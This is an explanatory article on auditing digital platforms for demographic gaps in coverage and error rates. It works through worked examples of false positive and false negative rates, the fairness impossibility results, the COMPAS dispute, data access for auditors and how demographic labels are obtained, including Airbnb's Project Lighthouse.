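# Auditing digital platforms for unequal coverage and error rates across demographic groups

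## What these audits measure

An audit for unequal coverage and error rates systematically compares how well a digital platform serves different groups of people. The platform may be a search engine, a social network, a marketplace, an advertising system or a data broker (a company that collects personal records and sells them to other businesses). A platform can fail to cover a person, by having no record of them or never reaching them, or it can reach them and make an error, as when a moderation filter deletes a harmless post. Either failure can affect some groups more than others, and users who see only their own results are unlikely to notice.

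The practice grew out of civil rights work. In *AI Auditing*, Head and Metaxa trace it to the 1940s, when activists visited landlords to see whether they treated people of colour equally. According to the US Department of Housing and Urban Development's *Paired Testing and the Housing Discrimination Studies* (2014), fair housing groups have used paired testing since the 1960s, sending two testers with equivalent backgrounds who differ only in a trait such as race. Researchers later tested employers by mailing them résumés under different names, and in *Auditing Algorithms* (2014), Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues proposed applying the method to internet platforms.

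### Coverage and error

*Coverage* is the share of a group's members, or of their activity, that a system reaches or includes in its data. If 10,000 people over 65 live in a city and a phone-location dataset includes 3,000 of them, the dataset covers 30% of that group. Whether an auditor counts members or activity often depends on what data a company will release. *Leveraging Administrative Data for Bias Audits* (Coston, Lu and colleagues, 2020) examines SafeGraph, a company that uses phone apps that track location to compile counts of visits to shops, schools and other places. Because SafeGraph does not give researchers records of individual devices, the paper defines coverage as the proportion of a place's visits that the data recorded, and tests whether that proportion varied with the visitors' age and race.

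Every coverage figure is a share of a *reference population*, an outside count or list, such as a census or a voter roll, that represents everyone the system should cover. For SafeGraph, Coston and colleagues used records of who voted in North Carolina in 2018. A *demographic group* is a set of people who share an attribute such as age, sex, race, language or disability. For example, an auditor of an online marketplace might compare sellers under 30 with sellers over 60.

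An *error rate* is the share of a stated set of cases in which the system's answer is wrong. If an age-guessing app is far off on 40 of 1,000 photographs of women over 60, its error rate on those photographs is 4%, and its rate on photographs of young men may be quite different. To call an answer wrong, the auditor needs *ground truth*, the answers that the audit treats as correct. If a social network's filter removes a post as hate speech and trained reviewers find nothing hateful in it, the reviewers' verdict is the ground truth and the removal counts as an error. Ground truth can itself be wrong, because reviewers misjudge posts and censuses miss people, and these mistakes affect the audit's results.

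### Four outcomes of a yes/no decision

Many platform decisions are yes-or-no choices, such as whether to remove a post or approve a seller. "Positive" means the system found what it was built to detect, whether or not that is good for the person. Suppose a social network screens 1,000 accounts for fakes, and the auditor knows that 100 of them are fake.

| | Account is fake | Account is genuine | Total |
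|---|---|---|---|
| System flags it | 80 (true positives) | 45 (false positives) | 125 |
| System passes it | 20 (false negatives) | 855 (true negatives) | 875 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The system makes 65 mistakes, 45 false positives and 20 false negatives, so its overall error rate is 6.5%. The two kinds of mistake hurt different people. A false positive locks a real user out of their account, while a false negative leaves a scammer's account active.

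Suppose a second group of 1,000 accounts also has 100 fakes, but here the system wrongly flags 60 genuine users and misses only 5 fakes. That is also 65 mistakes, a 6.5% error rate, yet genuine users in the second group are a third more likely to lose their accounts. An auditor who recorded only the overall rate would miss this gap, so auditors fill in all four cells for each group before they calculate anything. They can then divide the false positives by all genuine accounts, which gives the chance that a genuine user is flagged, or by all flagged accounts, which gives the share of flags that are wrong.

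### Why coverage and error belong together

Error rates include only the people a system covers, so a group's error rate can look excellent because the system has dropped the group's hard cases.

Imagine a service that checks the identity of people opening accounts online. For one group it finds a record for 700 of every 1,000 applicants and gets 630 of those right. Its accuracy among the people it covers is 90%, but the chance that a member of the group gets correct service is

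coverage × accuracy among those covered = 0.70 × 0.90 = 0.63,

or 63%. For another group the service finds 950 of every 1,000 and gets 836 right, which is 88% accuracy and an 83.6% chance of correct service. On accuracy alone the first group comes out two points ahead. Count everyone who applied, and it is more than 20 points behind.

A system can improve its accuracy by serving fewer people. Suppose the 300 applicants without a record are mostly young people and recent arrivals with little documented history, and that the service would be right about half of them if it had to answer. It would then get 780 of the 1,000 right, or 78%. Turning those 300 away raises its accuracy to 90%, but it serves 150 fewer people correctly.

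The same group can have both lower coverage and higher error rates. In *Measuring Biases in a Data Broker's Coverage*, Kaplan, Mislove and Sapieżyński found that Hispanic voters were more likely than white voters to be missing from the records of Experian, a data broker, and also more likely to have the wrong age on file.

Multiplying a group's coverage by its accuracy is valid only when the auditor measures accuracy on covered members of that group, not on a general test set. Coverage is also not always a benefit, since someone missing from a list that marketers use to push high-interest loans may be better off. Reporting coverage and accuracy separately as well as their product is therefore safer, because readers can see which one causes the gap between groups.

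### Who audits, and what they can see

A platform's own staff can audit it most closely because they can read the code and logs and talk to the engineers. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) describes a framework for internal audits by Raji and colleagues, with five stages: scoping, mapping, collecting documents and other artifacts, testing, and reflection. The weakness of internal audits is that the company also chooses the question. SafeGraph checked its own data by estimating the demographics of its device users from the neighbourhoods where the devices spent the night. It compared the national totals with the census and concluded that the data was "well-sampled across demographic categories". Coston and colleagues praised the company for publishing its data and code. But when they looked at individual places, the level at which many researchers were using the data, they found that it missed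 older and non-white voters more often.

Regulators, contracted auditors and approved researchers see whatever the company or the law allows. The European Union has the most detailed rules on this access. Under its Digital Services Act, the largest platforms publish yearly assessments of the risks they pose, and outside auditors assess their safeguards (Scott and Jahangir, 2026, *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*). Researchers can apply directly to a platform for public data, but a national regulator must vet them before they can get internal data. *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, a guide from the Irish regulator Coimisiún na Meán, lists the conditions, which include independence from commercial interests and a request limited to the data the research needs. Since 29 October 2025, platforms must comply with requests that meet the criteria (European Commission,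 2025, *New measures unlock access to data from largest online platforms*). In a September 2026 keynote, Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS reported that regulators had yet to approve a single request for internal data, according to Bruns's notes in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026).

When auditors get only partial access, the data a company hands over can look adequate but mislead them. In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) simulated audits of two prediction models, one for reoffending and one for healthcare coverage. They gave the auditor either summary statistics, individual records with the model's outputs, or individual records without them. Common ways of trimming and anonymising individual records made the estimated gaps between groups much less reliable. An accurate table of true positives, false positives, true negatives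 and false negatives for each group may therefore be more useful to an auditor than heavily trimmed or anonymised individual records.

Auditors without internal access work *black-box*, seeing only a system's inputs and outputs, or only what any customer sees. Sandvig and colleagues describe the main methods. Researchers can ask users to share what the platform showed them, collect public pages with a script (scraping), create fake accounts that differ in one trait (sock puppets), or recruit people to carry out set tasks. Volunteers may not include enough of the group in question, scraping reaches only what a script can request, and fake accounts and scripts may break a platform's terms of service or the law. Platforms have also reduced official access to their data. *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) recounts that Twitter, now X, ended free academic access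 to its data interface in 2023, and that Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used tool for tracking public posts, in 2024.

Researchers disagree about how much outside auditors lose by having only black-box access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors should have at least this access, because querying a system gives concrete evidence of how that particular system behaves. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper and colleagues (2024) argue that auditors who can also inspect a model's inner workings and documentation can scrutinise it far more thoroughly.

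In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained 1,650 small classifiers, programs that sort cases into two classes. They had a simulated auditor estimate each classifier's fairness gap, the difference in its average prediction between two groups. They varied how much of the classifier's internal workings the auditor could see, how many queries it could make (from 4 to 100) and how much computing power it had. More queries and more computing power improved the estimates more than seeing the internal workings did.

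That is encouraging for outsiders, but the classifiers were tiny, with five inputs each, and the experiment measured a gap in average predictions, which doesn't require ground truth. Getting ground truth is often the hardest part of measuring errors. Goyal and colleagues also simulated a developer who answers an auditor's query with the output for a different input, and in that case access to the classifier's internals was decisive. So an outsider with enough queries can measure a gap well but has much less protection against a platform that wants to hide one. Measuring coverage requires a list of people from another source, so that the outsider can check how many of them are in the system.

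### Disparity and discrimination

A *disparity* is the difference or ratio between two groups' rates. In the identity-check example, the difference is 20.6 percentage points and the ratio is about 0.75. Calling a disparity *discrimination* is a legal or moral judgement that cannot be made from these figures alone.

A gap between groups can have many causes. Coston and colleagues suggest two possible causes of low coverage of older people in phone data. Older people may own or use fewer smartphones, or they may live more often in rural areas, where poor reception keeps phones of every age group out of the data. The audit does not distinguish between the two, and they argue that it doesn't need to for policy purposes, because older people are undercounted either way.

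Paired testing matches testers on everything except race. This comes closer to isolating how race itself affects a landlord's treatment of them, but it leaves out disadvantages correlated with race, such as lower average income. HUD notes that researchers on its 2012 national study thought such matching could understate discrimination. An audit of coverage and error rates usually compares groups without matching them, so it detects gaps whatever their cause but is less useful for explaining them.

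US courts distinguish treating someone worse because of race from applying a neutral practice whose effects fall unequally, known as disparate impact. The Supreme Court has recognised disparate-impact claims in employment and housing. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator of consumer lending, recently issued a rule stating that the main credit discrimination statute does not authorise such claims, as Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* reports. State law can still differ. New Jersey's regulations, for example, apply disparate impact to lending, housing and employment, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026). The National Urban League and a Massachusetts community development association sued over the federal rule on 29 October 2026 (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of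 Fair Lending Protections*). If the rule stands, the same measured gap could support a federal claim against a mortgage lender under housing law, but not against a credit card company.

Sandvig and colleagues argue that a harmful pattern deserves public scrutiny even when no law forbids it and no engineer intended it. Zaccour and colleagues describe gaps between groups as a diagnostic tool and a starting point for auditors, which seems right.

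### The steps of an audit

An audit roughly follows the order below, but an auditor who finds out late that one group has too few cases often has to go back and redraw the groups.

1. State the question: which platform, which topic (housing, jobs, moderation) and which attribute a gap might follow. Head and Metaxa treat these three as the main components of an audit's design.
2. Choose the rate and its *denominator*, the set of people or cases by which the auditor divides the count.
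3. Define the demographic groups, and decide whether membership rests on what people say about themselves or on how others perceive them.
4. Where nobody has recorded membership, estimate it, for instance from surnames and places of residence.
5. Measure coverage against a reference population, and check whom that population itself leaves out.
6. Assemble test cases and ground truth, run the system, and count the four outcomes for each group.
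7. On an advertising platform, measure who actually sees the ads, since the audience can differ from the one the advertiser requested.
8. Work out how large a gap chance alone could produce, above all for small groups.
9. Report the rates with their denominators and their uncertainties, put the findings to the platform, and measure again after it makes changes.

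## Choosing the rate and its denominator

An auditor who has filled in the four outcomes for each group still has to decide what to divide by what. Three rates cover most audits. If TP, FP, TN and FN stand for a group's true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives, then

- false positive rate = FP ÷ (FP + TN)
- false negative rate = FN ÷ (FN + TP)
- false discovery rate = FP ÷ (FP + TP)

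The false positive rate matters most to a user who wants to know how likely a filter is to remove their post when it breaks no rules, while the false discovery rate matters more to a moderator reviewing flagged posts.

A workable rule is to ask who could have suffered the harm being measured. Those people, or their cases, are the denominator. Only the author of a harmless post can suffer a wrongful removal, so the denominator for that harm is harmless posts. A missed threat harms its target, so the denominator for missed threats is all threats aimed at members of the group. An auditor who sorts missed threats by author instead measures how often each group's own threats escape removal, and a high rate there may even be an advantage to the group.

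The rule also helps where a system makes many comparisons per person. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, between 2012 and 2020 the US pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition that wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters, disproportionately in non-white neighbourhoods. Staff confronted people, expelled some and searched an 11-year-old girl. Developers usually report a false match rate, the share of comparisons between two different people that the system declares a match. But an innocent customer's risk on each visit also depends on how many comparisons the system makes. With a false match rate of 1 in 100,000 and a watchlist of 1,000 faces, that customer would face roughly a 1% chance of a wrong match on every visit, if the comparisons were independent. If a chain puts its cameras mostly in some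 neighbourhoods, residents there run a higher risk even when the rate per visit is the same everywhere.

The Federation also counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the US tied to face recognition as of March 2026, mostly of Black people. To turn this numerator into a rate, an auditor would need to know how many searches police ran for suspects of each race.

### One filter, two groups

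Suppose a social network's filter screens 1,000 posts from each of two groups of users. Group A's counts match those in the fake-account table above, and group B breaks the rules three times as often.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Violating posts | 100 | 300 |
| – caught | 80 | 240 |
| – missed | 20 | 60 |
| Harmless posts | 900 | 700 |
| – flagged | 45 | 35 |
| – passed | 855 | 665 |
| False positive rate | 45/900 = 5% | 35/700 = 5% |
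| False negative rate | 20/100 = 20% | 60/300 = 20% |
| False discovery rate | 45/125 = 36% | 35/275 = 13% |
| Wrong flags as a share of all posts | 4.5% | 3.5% |
| All errors as a share of all posts | 6.5% | 9.5% |

The filter flags 1 in 20 harmless posts and misses 1 in 5 violating posts in both groups, so the groups have the same false positive and false negative rates. Yet more than a third of the flags on group A's posts are wrong, compared with about one in eight for group B. The overall error rate, by contrast, is higher for group B, because the filter misses violating posts more often than it flags harmless ones and a larger share of group B's posts are violating.

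All of these figures are correct, so the auditor has to choose based on what happens after a post is flagged. If the platform deletes flagged posts at once, the people at risk are those who write harmless posts, and the false positive rate shows no gap. If moderators tend to reject appeals because the filter flagged the post, the harm falls on flagged users, and those in group A are almost three times as likely to be innocent. Someone deciding how many staff an appeals desk needs would want wrong flags as a share of all posts, since that predicts the workload from each group.

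### Why the rates cannot all be equal

Group A's higher false discovery rate follows from its lower *base rate*, the share of cases that are truly positive. Call the base rate p. Out of n posts, the filter catches n × p × (1 − false negative rate) and wrongly flags n × (1 − p) × false positive rate. Dividing the wrong flags by the right ones gives

FP ÷ TP = [(1 − p) ÷ p] × [false positive rate ÷ (1 − false negative rate)]

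The first bracket is 9 for group A, where p is 10%, and 2.33 for group B, where p is 30%. The second is 0.05 ÷ 0.80 = 0.0625 for both groups. Multiplying the two gives 0.56 wrong flags for every right one in group A and 0.15 in group B, so the false discovery rates are 36% and 13%.

Chouldechova (2017) rearranged this equation in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* to show that when base rates differ, a system whose flags are equally reliable for both groups cannot also have equal false positive and false negative rates. Suppose the platform wanted flags on group A's posts to be as reliable as flags on group B's, while still catching 80 of group A's 100 violating posts. It could then wrongly flag only about 12 of group A's 900 harmless posts, a false positive rate of 1.3%. Group B's rate is 5%, so its harmless posts would be almost four times as likely to be removed.

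The rates can still all match if the base rates are equal, if the filter never flags a harmless post, or if it never catches a violating one. However, few real filters avoid flagging any harmless posts, and a filter that catches no violating posts is useless.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related theorem for systems that give each case a probability instead of a yes or no. The first condition is that scores are *calibrated* in each group, so that about 30% of the people who score 30% are truly positive. The second is that truly negative people have the same average score in both groups, and the third is that truly positive people have the same average score in both groups. A system can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates.

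The proof starts from calibration, which makes the scores in a group add up to the number of positives in it. If p is the group's base rate, x the average score of its negatives and y the average score of its positives, then (1 − p)x + py = p, so x = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × (1 − y). Two groups with different base rates can share the same x and y only if y = 1 and x = 0, which means every positive scores 100% and every negative scores zero. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that a system that comes close to meeting all three conditions must come close to one of the two exceptions, equal base rates or perfect prediction, so a platform can't avoid the conflict by accepting small gaps.

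Both papers responded to a dispute over COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants on how likely they are to reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that COMPAS rated black defendants who did not go on to reoffend as high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants who did not. The developer, Northpointe, answered that a high-risk rating was about equally reliable for both races. Chouldechova reanalysed ProPublica's data on 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and confirmed both findings. In those data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. Given those base rates, if the ratings were equally reliable and the false negative rates were equal, the false positive rate for black defendants would have to be about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants. Chouldechova also found large gaps at a higher cutoff for "high risk", after critics had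 objected that ProPublica's cutoff was too low.

### Replies to the theorem

Kleinberg and colleagues deliberately made no recommendation about which condition to give up. Chouldechova showed that if a high-risk rating brings a fixed extra penalty, innocent members of the group with the higher false positive rate receive a larger average penalty, and the difference equals the size of the penalty times the gap in false positive rates. On a platform that suspends flagged accounts for 30 days, if the false positive rates are 5% and 10%, innocent users in the second group would be suspended for an average of 1.5 more days. That supports using the false positive rate whenever a flag is a punishment. When a risk score decides who gets extra help, the false negative rate is the better choice because the people harmed are those who needed help and weren't flagged.

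In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) doubt that equal error rates are a good goal, so they think the theorem matters less than it seems. They argue that applying one standard to everyone will generally produce unequal error rates, because these depend on how risk is spread within each group. This can happen even when base rates are equal. Suppose a filter estimates the probability that each post breaks the rules, its estimates are exactly right, and the platform removes every post above 50%.

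| | Group C | Group D |
|---|---|---|
| Posts above the threshold | 200, each 80% likely to violate | 200, each 60% likely to violate |
| Posts below the threshold | 800, each 5% likely to violate | 800, each 10% likely to violate |
| Violating posts in total | 160 + 40 = 200 | 120 + 80 = 200 |
| False positive rate | 40/800 = 5% | 80/800 = 10% |
| False negative rate | 40/200 = 20% | 80/200 = 40% |

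The platform holds every post to the same standard, and both groups violate the rules equally often, but group D's error rates are twice as high. Corbett-Davies and Goel conclude that a gap in error rates cannot by itself show that someone applied a harsher standard to one group. A harsher standard affects how a system treats people near the threshold, whereas error rates average over everyone on either side of it. Economists call this the problem of *infra-marginality*.

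They also warn that forcing the rates to match can do damage. In the Broward County data, the best way to equalise false positive rates was to set a stricter threshold for white defendants and a more lenient one for black defendants. They argue that this could leave both communities worse off if violent crime mostly harms people in the offender's own community. Another way to match the rates was to make the predictions for black defendants worse, until the tool could barely distinguish those who would reoffend from those who would not.

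This argument is a strong reason not to treat an error gap as proof of a double standard. It is a weaker reason for platform auditors to ignore the gap, since group D's innocent users lose twice as many posts whatever the cause. Corbett-Davies and Goel say that designers often have little room to change how risk is distributed, because the available data limit them. That may be true of a court that relies on existing criminal records, but a platform trains its own filter. If group D's posts are hard to classify because the training data contained little of its dialect, the platform can pay for more data in that dialect.

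An auditor who suspects a double standard can check calibration by testing whether posts with the same score turn out to violate the rules equally often in each group. Scores can pass this test and still be used to discriminate. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that wants to avoid lending to black applicants and scores everyone on postcode alone. If black applicants mostly live in postcodes with high default rates, and black and white applicants in the same postcode default equally often, the scores are calibrated. The bank can still use them to turn down nearly every black applicant, including those with excellent finances.

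Corbett-Davies and Goel show that a group's false positive rate can fall under a policy that arguably harms the group. Suppose prosecutors begin charging many more black people with minor drug offences, and courts release these low-risk defendants before trial. The false positive rate for black defendants falls because the denominator now includes more people who were never likely to be detained. The same thing can happen on a platform by accident. If the filter in the first example also starts screening 900 of group A's birthday greetings and flags none of them, group A's false positive rate halves to 2.5%, but the same 45 posts still disappear. An auditor should therefore report which posts the filter screened and, when comparing two years, check that the set did not change.

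### Ratios, differences and single scores

Once the auditor has a rate for each group, they can express the gap as a ratio or a difference, and the two can disagree. Suppose a system makes errors on 1% of cases in one group and 2% in another. The second group's error rate is twice as high, but the accuracy rates are 99% and 98%, a ratio of 0.99, which makes the system look almost even. It would easily pass a ratio test of favourable outcomes, such as the four-fifths rule that US regulators use in hiring. The difference is one percentage point whether the auditor compares error rates or accuracy rates.

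The ratio shows how much worse one group's risk is, and the difference shows how many people that affects. If each group posts a million harmless messages a day, false positive rates of 1% and 2% mean 10,000 more wrongful removals for the second group. Rates of 0.001% and 0.002% have the same ratio but mean only 10 more wrongful removals. Readers need both numbers and the group rates they came from.

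Face recognition researchers have tried to summarize differences in error rates between groups in a single fairness score. *Evaluating Proposed Fairness Models for Face Recognition Algorithms* (Howard, Laird and colleagues, 2022) tested two of these scores on 126 algorithms, using US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) error rates for eight demographic groups. The Fairness Discrepancy Rate, from the Swiss institute Idiap, uses the largest differences between groups, while the Inequity Rate, from NIST scientists, uses the largest ratios.

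In their sample data, groups' false match rates ran from 0.001% to about 0.05%, and their false non-match rates (the share of comparisons between two photos of the same person that the system fails to match) ran from 1.29% to 6.54%. The highest false match rate is about 50 times the lowest but only 0.05 percentage points above it. The highest false non-match rate is about 5 times the lowest and more than 5 points above it. With the two kinds of error weighted equally, the difference-based score is 0.97 and the ratio-based score is about 16. On both scales, 1 is perfectly fair.

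Howard and colleagues found that this was typical. More than 95% of the difference-based scores fell between 0.9 and 1, and false matches, the errors that can lead to a wrongful arrest, hardly affected the score until they had more than 99% of the weight. The ratio-based score responded to both kinds of error, but it has no upper limit and is undefined when any group has zero errors. They proposed a third score that avoids both problems, based on the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. They also point out that merging groups can hide a gap. Three groups with 5, 5 and 10 errors score 0.25, but combining the first two gives 10 and 10, which scores zero.

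Scores that use only the best and worst groups also ignore how many groups have high error rates. A system with error rates of 2%, 2%, 2% and 6% across four groups gets the same score as one with 2%, 6%, 6% and 6%. In *Beyond base metric* (2026), Monnier, George and colleagues show that different ways of combining group gaps into one number can give conflicting verdicts on the same system, and argue that auditors should justify the method they choose.

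A 2026 study by Fime, a company that tests payment and identity products, and academic partners compared 19 fairness metrics for face recognition. Its summary, *When fairness metrics disagree operational implications for face recognition systems*, explains that different metrics can lead to different conclusions and that the right one depends on the type of bias in question. Sanon (2026), in *Certifying fairness in face recognition*, presents the study as evidence that no single metric is reliable. NIST has reached a similar conclusion, according to *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026). *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) notes that an international standard, ISO/IEC 19795-10, now governs how testers report differences between groups.

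*When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (Alsayed, 2026), a separate paper with nearly the same title, is weaker evidence. Alsayed sorted people in a set of face photographs into four groups by the first letter of their names and reported substantial disagreement between metrics. But in the paper's results table, accuracy, false positive rate and false negative rate all rank the four groups in the same order.

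### When the system gives no answer

Every rate so far assumes that the system gave an answer. In *Algorithmic Exclusion*, Tucker (2023) uses the title phrase for cases in which an algorithm lacks the data to make a prediction about someone. Tucker distinguishes this from algorithmic bias, in which the system makes a prediction that reflects existing inequality. In one study, researchers recruited 35,000 people and asked 14 data brokers to predict their age and gender. The broker with the most predictions made them for 14,342 people, and eight brokers made them for fewer than 600. Tucker argues that data are more often missing for poorer people, because brokers link records by address, email or phone number, which poorer people tend to change or lack more often. Audits rarely look for this problem. In one audit framework that Tucker examined, only one of the 12 components concerned input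 data.

Auditors commonly leave out cases where the system gives no answer, count them as errors, or report them separately. Suppose a group writes partly in a language that the moderation filter can't read. Of the group's 100 violating posts, the filter reads 60 and catches 54. Of its 900 harmless posts, the filter reads 500 and flags 25. The 440 posts the filter can't read stay up.

| How the auditor counts unread posts | False negative rate | False positive rate |
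|---|---|---|
| Leaves them out | 6/60 = 10% | 25/500 = 5% |
| Counts them all as errors | 46/100 = 46% | 425/900 = 47% |
| Counts what happened to them | 46/100 = 46% | 25/900 = 3% |

Leaving out unread posts makes the filter look twice as good at catching this group's violations as it was for groups A and B. Counting them all as errors includes 400 harmless posts that rightly stayed up. The last row matches what the platform does. If the platform instead held unread posts until a moderator checked them, those 400 harmless posts would be delayed, and the 47% would be closer to the truth. As with coverage and accuracy, the auditor should report the parts (here 44% unanswered, and the error rates among answered cases) alongside a combined rate, which should reflect what the platform does when it has no answer.

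A missing record can also protect someone, as with the list used to push high-interest loans. Tucker notes that unusual names and frequent moves made it harder for the Nazis to identify Romani and Sinti people, and saved many lives.

Missing data are hardest to find when no one has marked them as missing. Akpinar, Lipton and Chouldechova (2024), in *The Impact of Differential Feature Under-reporting on Algorithmic Fairness*, studied government risk models, such as those that help officials decide which families to investigate for child neglect. In the US, agencies often have medical claims for people on public insurance but not for people with private insurance. If a parent on public insurance and a parent with private insurance each had four mental health appointments, the record may show four for the first and zero for the second. That zero looks the same as a true zero, so the model produces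 an answer for both parents and the audit finds no unanswered cases.

Gaps in a field distort a model's training, by weakening the link it learns between that field and the outcome, and then its predictions about each new person. Akpinar and colleagues measured the effect as the change in the share of each group that a model selects when it uses incomplete instead of complete records. In theory the gaps can narrow disparities, but in real data they usually widened them. Standard methods for handling missing data generally failed because they require the missing values to be identified. The researchers' own corrections had some success in reducing the disparities.

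An auditor can look for the problem by comparing how often each field is zero in each group. A large gap may reflect a real difference between the groups, so the next step is to check a sample of the zeros against another source, such as the people themselves.

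## Choosing the demographic groups

An auditor has to decide which attributes to compare, how finely to divide each one, and how to learn which group each person belongs to. Two auditors can apply the same formula to the same system and find different gaps because they divided its users differently. For example, one might find no gap between Asian and white users, while the other separates Indian from Chinese users and finds a large one.

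Auditors can start by considering how the system could fail people. A filter trained on standard English may misjudge posts in a dialect, and an identity check that relies on credit records will work poorly for recent immigrants. Anti-discrimination law adds attributes such as race, sex, age, religion and disability, for which a gap may have legal consequences. Auditors should write down their groups before they see any results, because anyone who tries enough ways of dividing users will eventually find a gap by chance.

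### Where the label comes from

One person can have several demographic labels. Someone who identifies as Native American may look white to strangers, live in a mostly Hispanic neighbourhood and fall into an advertising platform's "Hispanic" audience. The label an auditor needs depends on the audit's question.

| Source of the label | Question it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Self-report | Does the platform cover or serve a community as well as others? | Few people answer, and they may be unusual |
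| Perception by raters | Do other users discriminate? | Raters may see more or less than those users did |
| Official records | How many people on a list does the platform miss? | Omits anyone not on the list |
| Make-up of the neighbourhood | Does the platform treat whole areas differently? | Hides differences between neighbours |
| The platform's own guess | What does the platform do with its own categories? | Misses people who don't behave as the software expects |

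Self-report is the natural choice for measuring coverage because censuses also generally ask people to describe themselves, so the platform's count and the population count are based on the same kind of answer. But answers can be hard to get. Osoba, He and colleagues (2026), in *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints*, report that only about 6% of LinkedIn's US members have stated their race or ethnicity in its voluntary survey. When the researchers tried to correct statistically for who had chosen to answer, they got the direction of the gaps right but struggled to estimate their size. LinkedIn therefore now also uses estimates based on surnames and places of residence.

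Official records can mix self-identified and perceived race in the same column. The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act requires US lenders to report mortgage applicants' race. If someone applying in person declines to give it, the lender records a judgement based on their appearance or surname.

A platform's own guesses about users' demographic groups can be good on average and still skew an audit. Matthew, Miller and Tucker (2024), in *Algorithmic Bias and Historical Injustice*, bought Facebook adverts in 2017 aimed at "ethnic affinity" groups, which Facebook inferred from what users liked and posted. The adverts reached over 531,000 people across 192 US media markets, and each group's adverts went mostly where the census counted more of that group. But those aimed at Black users reached more people, relative to the local Black population, in states where slavery was legal in 1861. Matthew and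 colleagues argue that this happened because Black users in those states differed more from other users in the cultural content they engaged with, which made them easier to identify.

An audit that relied on these guesses would mostly measure how the platform treats the Black users who are easiest to recognise. It could miss unequal treatment if those users are better off than other Black users, or exaggerate it if they are worse off. Platforms also make no guess about some users, such as those whose age or gender Google's advertising system lists as "unknown".

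### Perceived race at Airbnb

Hosts who discriminate act on what they believe about a guest, so Airbnb measures race as others perceive it. Its system, Project Lighthouse, started in the US in 2020, after guests had used the hashtag #AirbnbWhileBlack to describe hosts turning them away. Basu, Berman and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring discrepancies in Airbnb guest acceptance rates using anonymized demographic data*, explain the steps:

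1. Airbnb counts how many booking requests hosts accepted and rejected for each US guest.
2. It blurs these counts until every record matches at least k − 1 others, a standard called k-anonymity, and drops records that are too unusual to match.
3. It sends guests' photos and first names to an outside partner, which assigns each guest a perceived race. Encryption stops Airbnb from tracing these labels back to accounts.
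4. The system alters some labels so that each set of matching records contains more than one race. Otherwise, anyone who knew which set a guest was in might learn that guest's label.
5. Airbnb compares acceptance rates between the groups.

In the paper's small example, k is 2. Two guests have one acceptance each, one with one rejection and the other with two, and both end up with 1.5 rejections. A guest with 11 acceptances is removed from the data. In simulations, this blurring raised the smallest effect that the team could reliably detect by up to 20%, but a larger sample can offset this increase. *Measuring Data Quality for Project Lighthouse* (Bloomston, Burke and colleagues, 2025) describes how Airbnb now checks whether the blurred data are still good enough. Airbnb compares the data before and after blurring without the race labels, because it does not hold those labels alongside identifiable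 records.

Airbnb published its latest results in December 2024 in the *2024 Project Lighthouse Update*. The *booking success rate* is how often guests who click "Reserve" get a confirmed booking. Between 2021 and 2023, it rose from 91.4% to 94.8% for guests perceived as Black and from 94.1% to 96.2% for guests perceived as white. For the three other groups (Asian, Latino or Hispanic, and other or unknown), it rose from just over 93% to almost 96%.

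Airbnb highlights that the gap between Black and white guests' rates of failed booking attempts fell from 2.7 percentage points in 2021 to 1.4 in 2023. The ratio between the two rates changed much less. In 2021, 8.6% of Black guests' attempts failed, compared with 5.9% of white guests', a ratio of about 1.46. In 2023, the figures were 5.2% and 3.8%, a ratio of 1.37.

The booking success rate also includes Instant Book reservations, which hosts do not have to approve. Airbnb attributes part of the improvement to making Instant Book available to more guests. Wider access helps guests, but it can narrow the gap without any host becoming less biased.

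The partner sees each guest's photo, but Airbnb no longer shows photos to hosts until a booking is confirmed. A host who sees only a first name may form a different impression of the guest's race. Raters in this kind of audit should ideally see exactly what the person making the decision saw.

### The average of an area

When individual demographic labels are missing, assigning each user the average of their area can misstate who uses a platform. Suppose a district has 100,000 adults, 52% of them Black, and that 20% of Black adults and 40% of other adults use the platform. The district then has 10,400 Black users and 19,200 others, so 35% of its users are Black, while the area average would give 52%.

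An auditor who assumes that 52% of the 29,600 users are Black will count about 15,400 Black users, which is 30% of the district's Black adults. The other 14,200 users are 30% of the other adults. The true rates are 20% for Black adults and 40% for other adults, but coverage looks equal because the method assumes that users resemble their neighbours. SafeGraph's neighbourhood-based check of its own data had the same limitation. It could show whether the company had too few devices in Black neighbourhoods, but not whether it was missing Black residents within a neighbourhood.

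Area averages can also understate gaps in error rates. Suppose a filter wrongly flags 10% of harmless posts by Black users and 5% of those by other users, wherever they live. If users post equally often, the rate is 9% in a district where 80% of users are Black and 6% in one where 20% are. The gap between the districts is 3 points, but the gap between the groups is 5. Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines place with surname, reduces this problem but does not remove it.

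Neighbourhood is the right label when a company makes decisions by area. A shop chain that chooses where to install face recognition cameras, or a delivery service that chooses which postcodes to serve, treats everyone in an area alike.

### What broad categories and single attributes hide

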